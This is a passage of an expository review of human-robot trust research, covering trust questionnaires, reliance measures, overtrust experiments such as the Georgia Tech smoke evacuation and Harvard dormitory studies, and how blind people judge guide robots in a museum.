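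Korpan's objection concerns who helped develop the scales. Schaefer, for example, developed the Trust Perception Scale with undergraduates and experts from military and university laboratories, and validated it using a simulation of a soldier working with a robot. In one item, respondents rate how often the robot will "know the difference between friend and foe". Korpan proposes that the people a robot is meant to serve should choose the questions, try them after using the robot, and revise them. This would probably produce better questions for guide-robot users but make their scores hard to compare with anyone else's. A study could include a standard scale and a few questions written with users.

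### Watching what people do

Researchers can also record whether people follow a robot's directions, delegate a task to it, intervene while it works or take over from it. In the simulated dairy, they recorded how long operators left the pump on automatic. These records do not depend on how someone interprets a word like "sincere", but they measure reliance, and Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that records only reliance does not measure trust.

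People's ratings of a robot's trustworthiness can differ from their willingness to follow its requests. In an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, described by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, 40 people arrived to have lunch with a friend and found only the friend's robot. For some of them, it made obvious mistakes, such as moving in the wrong direction. It then asked everyone to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked. Twenty-six of the 40 explained their behaviour as following instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment.

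Different measures can rank the same partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants relied on a robot slightly more often than on a human partner (28% versus 22%) but gave it a lower trust rating during the task (3.30 versus 3.66). On Ullman and Malle's measure, the robot scored higher than the human. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants, so the reversals may be partly due to chance.

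Counting interventions does not measure trust when the user is unable to intervene. A researcher will record zero interventions both for a user who trusts a feeding arm and for one who cannot reach its stop switch. Pressing the button that makes the museum robot ask people to move is better evidence of trust than continuing to hold the handle, because the visitor could have waited or spoken to the people instead.

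### Why a high score does not show calibration

To judge calibration, researchers have to measure the robot's reliability as well as people's trust. Schaefer's scale makes the comparison fairly easy, because people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for instance, "function successfully". Suppose the users of two different feeding robots both estimate 75% at first and 90% after hearing an explanation of how their robot works.

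| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 95% | 70% |
| Expectation before the explanation | 20 points too low | 5 points too high |
| Expectation after the explanation | 5 points too low | 20 points too high |

The questionnaire alone would show the same 15-point gain for both robots, even though the explanation made Robot A's users better calibrated and made Robot B's users seriously overtrust it. A score of 6 out of 7 on the Jian scale would be even less useful, because no point on that scale corresponds to a success rate.

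Measuring reliability takes more trials than most sessions allow. If a robot delivers 18 of 20 bites, its observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish Robot A from Robot B. With 180 successes in 200 bites, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Researchers also need to define success as the user would. In their systematic review *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024) criticise the common assumption that users want a robot to do best on whatever researchers measure. A feeding robot's log may record a perfect delivery even if the spoon arrived while the user was talking.

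### A hidden operator

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls some or all of a robot that appears to act by itself. The operator can vary the one behaviour under study, such as how the robot apologises, and keep the rest much the same for every participant. Researchers can also test abilities that no robot yet has.

The operator also hides the problems of real robots. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* lists speech-recognition errors, slow replies and misread intentions. In that study, the researcher left the room and the robot managed the conversation by itself while it and the participant worked on puzzles. Participants trusted the responsive version of the robot more, but this advantage shrank as spoken communication broke down, an effect that a human operator who understood every sentence would have hidden. The breakdowns reduced the emotional side of trust more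 than judgments of the robot's reliability.

A robot controlled by a hidden operator can still malfunction. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), one person operated the robot for all 24 participants, and the researchers excluded ten of them because technical problems might have affected their trust. Excluding them makes sense in a study of reactions to a planned failure, but those ten sessions may have been the most informative about how people trust a robot that breaks down unpredictably.

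A Wizard of Oz study can show how people respond to a behaviour they believe the robot chose, but not whether their trust matches how reliable the robot would be on its own, because the operator is partly responsible for the success rate they see. Some participants may also not believe the robot is autonomous. In the Robot House, some people saw the robot as remote-controlled or as an extension of the researcher, so they may have been trusting the university rather than the robot.

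### Who takes part

Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak reviewed 87 papers with user studies of robots that physically help disabled or older people. Half of the papers included no disabled participants. Nearly all the early studies that helped shape a design included them, but most evaluations near the end of development used only non-disabled people. Some researchers called these evaluations pilots or proofs of concept, which suggested that studies with disabled people would follow, but the reviewers found only a few such follow-ups.

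Some researchers simulated disability with blindfolds or braces, but the reviewers warn against generalising from non-disabled participants. Trust results call for particular caution because a blindfolded student, who has no cane skills, is much less confident of managing without the robot than an experienced blind traveller, and can also take the blindfold off.

*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why researchers leave disabled people out of studies. Recruitment is difficult, partly because disabled people tend to have less access to technology. Many studies recruit college students, and barriers to higher education leave disabled people underrepresented among them. Getting to a laboratory can mean booking a carer and a vehicle and rearranging meals and medicines. Fast research schedules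 may not allow time for all this.

The same paper describes ways around these obstacles. One team rented a booth at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care and tested a robot arm with 24 people in four days. Another had ten people with motor impairments operate a robot remotely, then took the robot to one man's home for several week-long stays.

### Few people and short sessions

Even studies that include disabled people often include very few. If all six blind participants in Hata and colleagues' museum trial had said they trusted the robot, as many as 39% of similar visitors might still not trust it, because at that rate all six people in a random group would trust it one time in 20. A small study can still tell researchers a lot about each participant. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak recommend statistical methods developed for studies of a single person. In such a study, a person might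 use a robot for weeks while researchers compare the person's expectations with the robot's record.

Long studies also let the novelty of the robot wear off. Some of the Robot House participants said they were so absorbed by the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen to trust if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. A single session can't answer that question. However, the participants in the three long-term projects that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues describe were all technology enthusiasts, who may be more willing than most people to trust a robot.

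Questionnaires can be hard for people with disabilities to complete. A grid of twenty ratings is tedious to fill in with a screen reader. Someone who cannot use a keyboard may have to dictate their answers to the person who built the robot, which probably makes it harder to call the robot unreliable. Shorter forms would help, and Malle and Ullman (2023) report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that a ten-item version of their measure works well. Researchers would still need to check whether people give the same answers aloud as they do in private.

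### Staging risk

Trust as Lee and See define it involves vulnerability, so an experiment in which nothing can go wrong may not measure it. Salem and colleagues note that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a dangerous experiment. They also consider it unethical to tell participants falsely that a robot is faulty or hard to control, because this could cause stress. Even if the risk were real, participants might feel safe because they know a university has approved the study. Researchers have therefore used staged emergencies, such as a robot leading people through a building during a fire alarm, as well as stories and videos. Scharowski and colleagues showed viewers a video of a car that appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and afterwards told them that nobody had been in danger.

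Observing people who do not know they are in an experiment would avoid some of these problems, but Salem and colleagues accept that no ethics board would allow it. They would prefer longer studies in people's homes, where users already face the ordinary risks of eating or moving about and researchers have less need to invent any. Researchers should still tell users how often the robot fails, but they would need to ask what users expect first, because this information could change users' trust.

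## Do people trust robots too much?

In one of the best-known staged emergencies, held at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building, and whether they would still follow it if they had just watched it get lost. They concluded in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that people trusted the robot more than its performance justified.

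### A guide robot in a smoky corridor

The Georgia Tech press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The volunteers then closed the conference room door, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

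All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Because nobody refused, the experiment cannot show whether the mistake lowered trust a little or not at all. The groups were also small. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would still have no refusals about one time in 18.

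The researchers then tried more obvious failures. For several people, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another variation, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports combined figures in which 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail either followed it or stood by it, and all 13 who had not seen it fail followed it. Standing by a robot is weaker evidence of trust than following it. Most people directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but some of them may not have entered the room either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors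 during the emergency itself.

Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had paid attention almost entirely to the robot. When the researchers asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their answer from what they had just done. If so, the answers are not independent evidence that they followed the robot because they trusted it.

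Following the robot may also have been reasonable. Smoke filled the corridor people had entered through, and the robot pointed to another exit. Georgia Tech notes that people sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits and head for familiar entrances, and a guide robot could help correct this. The dark room test is much better evidence of overtrust, but fewer people faced that choice.

### The same question in a virtual maze

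The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot that got lost, because people in their online experiments had. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online workers find their way through two simulated mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a robot guide. The robot led them straight to the exit, took a roundabout route, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one experiment, participants stood to lose a $1 bonus if they took too long. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time.

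The table shows how many people used or followed the robot the second time. The maze figures include only people who chose the robot the first time.

| | After good guidance | After poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Maze with a simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Building with artificial smoke (main experiment) | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In both maze experiments, self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance. In the bonus version, 20 people chose the robot again after it had failed, without saying that they trusted it. Twelve of them mentioned curiosity, and two thought the robot did better than they would alone. Curiosity is a reasonable motive when a person can lose at most a dollar, but choices made out of curiosity are weak evidence of how people would treat a robot they depend on.

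In their main tests, Robinette and colleagues used only failures that participants could recognise. In pilot tests, they had tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising it had failed. When another robot kept colliding with a wall, participants did not understand what was wrong. The main results therefore show that people often abandon a robot after a failure they can see. The pilot tests may be a better guide to what happens when users cannot tell a robot has failed.

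### Why the two results differ

Wagner and colleagues model trust as a decision about risk. A person multiplies what they would lose if the robot failed by their estimate of the probability that it will fail, and compares the result with the risk they are willing to take. Seeing the robot fail should raise that estimate and make people less willing to follow it. People did become less willing to follow after a failure in the maze experiments, but not in the experiment with smoke.

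People may have followed the robot because they did not expect one that was bad at finding a meeting room to be bad at finding an exit. But in an online version that the researchers ran in a simulated office, far fewer people chose to follow the robot in an emergency if it had got lost on the way to a meeting than if it had taken a direct route. Stress is another possible explanation, since people in emergencies tend to become passive and accept instructions. But participants in the smoke experiment followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

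A more convincing explanation is that people in the online experiments were explicitly asked to choose. In the emergency maze, they were also told that about half of the people without a robot had survived. In the smoke experiment, people opened a door and found a robot pointing the way, and many did not notice the sign for the other exit. In Wagner and colleagues' framework, a situation calls for trust only if the person recognises that they have an alternative. Wagner and colleagues accept that the smoke experiment may not meet this condition. If it does not, the experiment showed how easily a robot can direct people's attention rather than how much they trusted it.

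### Odd requests and a locked door

The Robot House guests also went along with a faulty robot's odd requests, such as throwing away a friend's letters. The original report, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), adds that compliance depended on the type of request, for example whether its effects were reversible. So people did consider the consequences. The robot's navigation errors may also have seemed irrelevant, because driving the wrong way is little evidence of whether its owner wants the letters thrown away.

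In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether a robot could get into restricted-access Harvard dormitories by asking passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the small wheeled robot. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and posed as a delivery robot from a fictional company, Robot Grub. In others it waited inside and asked people to let it out. The table shows how often people helped.

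| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to trust robots too much. People were more willing to accept the robot with cookies because the cookies gave it an apparent purpose. Booth and colleagues report that several people in the smoke experiment likewise thought the robot seemed legitimate because of its lit-up sign. Although a sign or a box of cookies is evidence of purpose, anyone can add one to a robot.

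In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and people helped it in 13 of those. This result is hard to interpret because many people mentioned their fears only in an interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about concerns or hesitations, and some may not have thought of a bomb until then. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may also have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had guards and staff.

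Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but people can hold a door open for reasons other than trust. One woman said she let the robot in only to share a video of it on Snapchat. People may also be no more careless with robots than with each other. The experiment did not test how often people would let in a human stranger, but Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

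### Advice that people could not check

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system when its output conflicts with other information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied something close to this in a simulated drone mission, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

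In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the trials where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's summary, says that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

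Changing an answer can be reasonable for someone who believes the robot is good at the task. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. They would expect the following:

- participant right, robot wrong: 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144
- robot right, participant wrong: 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224

If these beliefs were correct, the robot would be right in 61% of disagreements, so the participant should switch to the robot's answer. But the robot was guessing, so the participant would have been right in 72% of them. The mistake is overestimating the robot, and many participants seem to have done this. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85.

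Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it had admitted it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult to infer from 12 trials. In the example above, a robot that was right 80% of the time would disagree in about 37% of trials, and would have about a one in four chance of disagreeing in six or more of the 12. A user who never learns the right answers would need many more disagreements to tell a good robot from a useless one.

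People who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and were not merely conforming. However, participants rated its intelligence after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having given in. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to people's decisions. This makes physical presence a less likely explanation for the smoke result, although Holbrook and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to throw books away when the robot asking them to do so was physically present.

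Bad advice can have lasting effects. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI system kept making the same kind of error as the system after they stopped using it. Someone who relies on a robot's descriptions for long enough could therefore become worse at noticing when those descriptions are wrong.

People seem warier of a robot's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser's understanding of ethics, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Judging right and wrong is very different from remembering a picture, so the study does not replicate Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. It also reports what people wrote about the advice, which may differ from how they would act on it.

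### Other reasons to follow a robot

Participants in a staged emergency may not feel at risk. In the smoke experiment, several people explained away the risk as part of the study, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. This objection applies less to Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, in which participants were in no danger and the imagined victims were other people. Participants reported taking the task seriously, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

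Some people may also have been obeying the experimenter. The volunteers in the smoke experiment had come to take part in a study, and the researchers had asked them to follow the robot. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers wondered whether people were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Most of the Robot House guests also said they had been following instructions. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem because passers-by did not know about the study until after they had met the robot. Most people who were alone turned the plain robot away.

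A third possibility is that people reasonably believed the robot knew more than they did, since a building's emergency robot might well have information about where the fire is. Wagner argued in Georgia Tech's press release that people think robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. It is reasonable for someone meeting the robot for the first time to overestimate what it knows, but the belief that it never makes mistakes is harder to defend after watching it go into the wrong room.

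Researchers can also label a choice as overtrust because it turned out badly. *The Development of Overtrust* asked people to imagine going on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could call to check on the cat, but calling meant missing a jungle trip. The robot eventually failed, and the researchers counted those who had decided not to call as overtrusting. Whether these people trusted the robot too much depends on how likely a failure was when they decided. Skipping one call may be sensible if the robot fails once in 10,000 meals, but reckless if it fails once in ten.

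The Georgia Tech researchers have continued this work with different methods. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) maintains that the group's experiments demonstrated overtrust but acknowledges that they left many factors unexplored. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people during a physical evacuation to predict how evacuees move, not to test whether an earlier failure would put them off. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) reports that people in the group's earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Everyone in the 2016 experiment may have followed the robot partly because there was no crowd to follow.

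### Older adults and parents

*A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues, reviews early research on whether older people rely too much on automation. In one simulation, a computer told people which medicines to take, when, and in what dose. It sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong one. Older participants trusted it more than younger ones and made more medication errors because they relied on it, even when it was only 67.5% accurate.

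The older participants monitored the computer at least as much as younger participants did, so a lack of attention does not explain this result. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who cannot remember their regimen have nothing to compare the instructions with, so checking more often does not help. The effect of age also depended on workload. Older people relied more on automation than younger people when they had several demanding tasks, but two studies with fewer tasks found no age difference.

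People can also distrust systems in their homes. In 2003, the technology company Honeywell tested a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of 11 older people. One woman took her medicine one minute outside the period the system allowed, and complained that it then reminded her to take it. At least one user said she did not trust the system. These studies are more than 20 years old, and unfamiliarity with computers, one of the causes Ho and colleagues propose, is probably less common among older people now.

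When a child uses a robot, a parent often decides whether to trust it. Wagner and colleagues describe a survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames that help children with mobility impairments move. The children's average age was under nine. Most parents expected their child to run, jump or climb in the device, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle any risky situation. Wagner and colleagues present these results as a warning about overtrust, but the 62% figure concerns trust in the child, and expecting a child to climb in the device is overtrust only if the device cannot do it safely.

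### When the user cannot see the exit sign

Most volunteers in the smoke experiment were college students, and most in the dormitory study were also students. The participants in the maze experiments were online workers. All the tasks in which people judged a robot's directions or advice were visual, involving exit signs, mazes on a screen or pictures shown for less than a second.

The smoke experiment suggests overtrust largely because people followed the robot when they could have read a sign. A blind person could not have read the sign, so following the robot might have been their best choice, even if they knew it had got lost earlier. They would also have been less likely to notice that a dark room had no exit, so a wrong direction could have put them in greater danger.

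The maze results may not transfer well either. About half of the people in the simulated emergency stopped using a robot after seeing it fail, but a blind user might not realise that a guide robot had taken a roundabout route. Disabled users may therefore be less likely than these participants to ignore evidence against a robot, and more likely to overtrust it because they never get that evidence. To test this, researchers would need to compare failures participants can hear or feel with failures they cannot. They would also need to give participants another way out that they could find and use without the robot, because otherwise participants would have to follow it whether or not they trusted it.

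## How do blind people judge a robot they cannot watch?

Blind people who walk with a guide robot cannot see what it steers around, so they judge it by other evidence. They feel it stop and turn, listen to people nearby, and compare its announcements with what they already know. How well this works depends on how much they can learn from the robot's movements and sounds.

### What comes through the handle

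The museum robot in Hata and colleagues' trial is a suitcase with motorised wheels. *Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar robot finds its way. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and software matches the measurements to a stored map to work out where the robot is and which way it faces. Once someone sets a destination on a smartphone, the software calculates the optimal path. On the way, the scanner detects obstacles, and three depth cameras track people so the robot can keep its distance from them.

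The software leaves a safety zone around each pedestrian. In a crowd, these zones can block every route, so the robot stops even when there is a way through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The version that Hata and colleagues tested has a handle with a touch sensor and four buttons. The user presses the top button to hear a description of the surroundings. The right button tells the robot to set off or, when people are in the way, to say "Excuse me, please move." The left button makes it ask for help. Descriptions play through the user's neck speaker, while a second speaker on the robot addresses bystanders.

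A user can feel through the handle when the robot stops, turns or backs up, but not why. It may have stopped because it had arrived, met a person or was taking a long time to plan a route. In Kamikubo and colleagues' trial, it also stopped when people loosened their grip and the touch sensor no longer detected a hand. This confused some participants. Sound can narrow down the possibilities. Participants often noticed when someone had just walked past, though one woman said she sometimes apologised to poles and walls. It is much harder to hear whether the people ahead are queuing or which way they are facing.

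### Three weeks in a museum

Hata and colleagues' six participants, aged 18 to 69, came to the museum once a week for three weeks. Each session lasted about two hours, including an hour of walking. The first session began with half an hour of training, in which participants practised using the buttons and tried every way of dealing with a blocked path. They then walked three routes while the museum was open to the public.

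The researchers staged some obstacles in addition to the real visitors, and did not tell participants that actors were involved. Two experimenters stood in a narrow passage until the participant spoke to them or had the robot do so. A foam block was in the way in the first week, two suitcases in the second, and a pushchair with a man looking at his phone in the third. Small groups of researchers also formed queues.

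The table shows how often each participant delegated a request to the robot instead of speaking to people themselves. Hata and colleagues report the percentages, and the counts are calculated from their figures for how many alerts each person acted on.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% (0 of 4) | 57% (4 of 7) | 13% (1 of 8) |
| P2 | 83% (5 of 6) | 88% (7 of 8) | 93% (25 of 27) |
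| P3 | 86% (6 of 7) | 100% (6 of 6) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| P4 | 100% (4 of 4) | 100% (7 of 7) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| P5 | 20% (1 of 5) | 100% (6 of 6) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| P6 | 0% (0 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) | 55% (6 of 11) |

Together, they delegated 16 of 31 requests in the first week, 31 of 39 in the second and 56 of 70 in the third, so nearly all of the increase in the share delegated came between the first and second weeks.

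P1, a 21-year-old man who goes out alone every day with a white cane, did not follow the general pattern. In the first week he did all the asking himself, because he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people and saw no need for help with something he could do. The second session was crowded and noisy, and people often could not hear him, so he used the robot's voice. In the third he went back to speaking for himself. The exact percentages are weak evidence, because a drop this large would happen about one time in ten even if he had been equally likely to delegate in the last two sessions.

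The others had different reasons for letting the robot speak. P4 said she was bad at calling out to strangers. P6 was not always sure that anyone was there, and having the robot speak felt less risky. P5 at first preferred to use his own voice when only two or three people were in the way, but by the end he left every request to the robot and said he trusted it more.

### Small movements as evidence

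P2 gradually came to interpret the robot's small movements as a search for a way round, and so learned to wait. P1 also learned to anticipate when the robot would back up. They could test the idea that it was searching, though imperfectly, by feeling whether it eventually set off again. It may have done so only because the people in front had walked away.

Waiting was usually reasonable. Over the three weeks, real visitors and other unstaged obstacles triggered 190 alerts. The participant got stuck for a long time or decided to act in only 39 of these cases. Acting on every alert would have disturbed many people who were about to move anyway.

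But people can interpret the same movements differently. P4 said she used the buttons when the robot stopped and started again in a way that seemed uncertain. P2 took similar movements as a reason to wait. Either response could be right, depending on what was in front of the robot.

In the third week, the robot several times detected a slanted wall too late and got stuck. It kept announcing that there was a wall. The actors moved it only after participants called for help and explained the problem, so anyone who thought the robot was still looking for a route could have waited a very long time. Hata and colleagues suggest that participants adjusted their trust to the effort the robot seemed to be making. Apparent effort is a risky guide because small movements may show that the software is still looking for a route, but not that it will find one. Several participants said that outside the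 study, they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers to move such a heavy machine.

### Why more delegation is not proof of calibrated trust

Participants delegated only the task of saying a fixed sentence to the people in front. P2 and P3 did so largely because the robot's voice carried better than theirs, which does not necessarily mean that they trusted its steering.

The questionnaires support this distinction. Over the three weeks, participants agreed more strongly that the robot should do the asking. Their ratings of its competence, which included how reliable it seemed, showed no consistent trend. Their confidence in deciding what to do in difficult situations did not rise reliably either, and P1's fell in the last week. With only six people, the study could easily have missed a modest change, but it gives little reason to think overall trust in the robot grew as fast as delegation.

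Even if trust did grow, it was not necessarily well calibrated. Judging that would require comparing how often bystanders moved when the robot asked with how often they moved when the participant asked, which the researchers do not report. They do mention that some foreign visitors did not understand the robot. When it mistook a queue for a crowd, "please move" was the wrong request, whether it came from the robot or the participant. P1's return to using his own voice may have been better calibrated than P5's switch to complete delegation, if the third session was quiet enough for people to hear him.

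In *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026), Chieko Asakawa, one of the researchers, says that many users "want the ability to choose." A low delegation rate may mean that a user is choosing well.

### Monitors and bosses

Kamikubo and colleagues had reached a rather different result at the same museum a year earlier. They first interviewed 14 blind people about getting around among other people. Two problems stood out, which were streams of people moving unpredictably and queues whose end or movement was hard to find. Thirteen people, three of them from the interviews, then walked four routes with the robot, choosing between three modes as they went:

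- In omakase mode, named after a Japanese word for leaving decisions to someone else, they simply followed the robot.
- In monitor mode, they asked it questions, such as how many people were in the way.
- In boss mode, they took charge by giving the robot commands or speaking to bystanders.

Participants knew that the robot drove itself, but that an experimenter walked a step behind it, answered the questions and spoke to bystanders on its behalf.

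Participants mostly asked what was happening before they acted. When standing people blocked the robot, 89% of switches out of omakase mode, in which participants simply followed the robot, were to monitor mode, in which they could ask about the situation. Their next switch depended on the answer. If the people were standing still, 89% of switches out of monitor mode were to boss mode, in which participants told the robot what to do. If people were just walking past, 79% were back to omakase mode. This is good evidence that participants distinguished between kinds of stops, although a person, not a machine, answered their questions.

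Participants usually preferred to speak to bystanders themselves. With a standing crowd, 64% of the commands in boss mode were participants' own requests or warnings to bystanders, and 27% told the robot to make them. Ten of the 13 wanted to lead when asking people something. One woman said that even if the robot told her she was in the right queue, "you still can't be sure," so it was better to ask the people around her. Another found strange movements unsettling, but said a brief explanation would remove the anxiety, for example that the robot was zigzagging to avoid people.

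The disagreement with the 2026 study is partly about how delegation is defined. Boss mode included telling the robot to speak, which Hata and colleagues count as delegation, so people who preferred boss mode were not rejecting delegation. Still, people in the earlier study did more of the talking themselves.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is who spoke for the robot. In Kamikubo and colleagues' 2025 study, delegating a request meant having a researcher ask, which offers little advantage to someone who can ask politely themselves. In Hata and colleagues' 2026 study, it meant pressing a button to play a loud synthetic voice. Time probably mattered too. Kamikubo and colleagues saw each person with the robot only once, and in the first week of the later study, three of the six participants delegated one request or none. If Hata and colleagues had stopped after that week,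 their results would have looked much more like the earlier ones. One of Kamikubo and colleagues' participants predicted that users would delegate less as they became more skilled, but most participants in the later study either came to delegate more of the talking or already delegated nearly all of it.

The earlier researchers also encouraged people to think aloud and invent commands, which may have led them to think they were supposed to take charge. Because the studies differed in all these ways and involved different people, their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

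### Owners and passers-by

People who use a guide robot have chosen to do so, but blind people also encounter robots that others are using. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 people with visual impairments about vacuum robots, delivery robots and drones, and asked separately about using these machines and encountering other people's. All 17 had used a vacuum robot, seven had flown a drone and two had ordered from a delivery robot. Six had come across delivery robots on the pavement, and nine had encountered drones in public.

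Owners followed their vacuum robots by ear. When the noise stopped, the robot had either finished or got stuck, and they checked its dock to find out which. Many could make a lost robot beep, but not once its battery had run out. One man had to get down on the floor and sweep his cane around to find the robot under a table. Others remembered where it tended to get stuck and looked there first, or blocked those places off.

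Participants could hear the robot running but could not tell by sound whether the floor was clean. Two had friends or family check the floor, and another used a service that connects blind people with sighted helpers by phone. Participants rated vacuum robots the safest of the three machines, at 5.9 out of 7, yet 15 of the 17 considered them a tripping hazard. One woman with low vision said she watched hers so closely that it defeated the purpose of having one.

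Passers-by had much less information about the robots. A man who came across a delivery robot in San Francisco heard something between bursts of traffic noise, touched it with his cane and then felt a box. He worked out that it was probably for deliveries, but he could not tell what it would do next. Another participant did not know whether such robots would stop, or whether anyone was monitoring them. Some worried that the robots would break their canes or confuse their guide dogs. Drones were harder to judge because a cane cannot detect them. One fell about five feet in front of a participant.

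In Lee and See's terms, an owner knows the machine's purpose and gradually learns about its performance, while a passer-by may have evidence of neither. One participant's trust in a drone depended on whether she knew the pilot. Knowing the pilot is a sensible substitute for knowing about the drone, but only when she can find out who is flying it. All 17 participants suggested that robots alert blind passers-by with a distinctive sound, and one wanted delivery robots and driverless taxis to recognise people with canes or guide dogs.

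### A robot that guides the hand

Touch can also give someone direct evidence of what to do. In *What My Eyes Can't See, A Robot Can Show Me*, Bonani, Oliveira and colleagues asked 12 blind people to fit seven foam shapes into a square box with help from Baxter, a two-armed robot. Each person had two attempts of up to 15 minutes. In one, Baxter only gave spoken instructions. In the other, it also let the person hold its arm, led their hand to the next piece, showed them where the piece went and corrected repeated mistakes.

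All 12 participants completed the puzzle with physical guidance, and two did so with speech alone. With physical guidance, they also placed each correct piece in about a third of the time it took with speech alone. Every participant found the robot's motor noise useful for telling where its arms were and whether they were moving.

Participants' ratings of the two robots differed far less than their results with them. On a seven-point scale, they gave the guiding robot 6.4 for competence and the speaking robot 5.7, although ten of them had failed with the speaking robot. One reason may be that participants often blamed themselves for what went wrong. Five mostly blamed themselves, five blamed both themselves and something else, and only two blamed something other than themselves. One thought the robot had been helping and "maybe I just did not understand it correctly." Another pointed out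 that the robot said "left" without specifying whose left. If users blame themselves when a robot gives poor instructions, their trust in it may hardly fall even when they know the task has failed.

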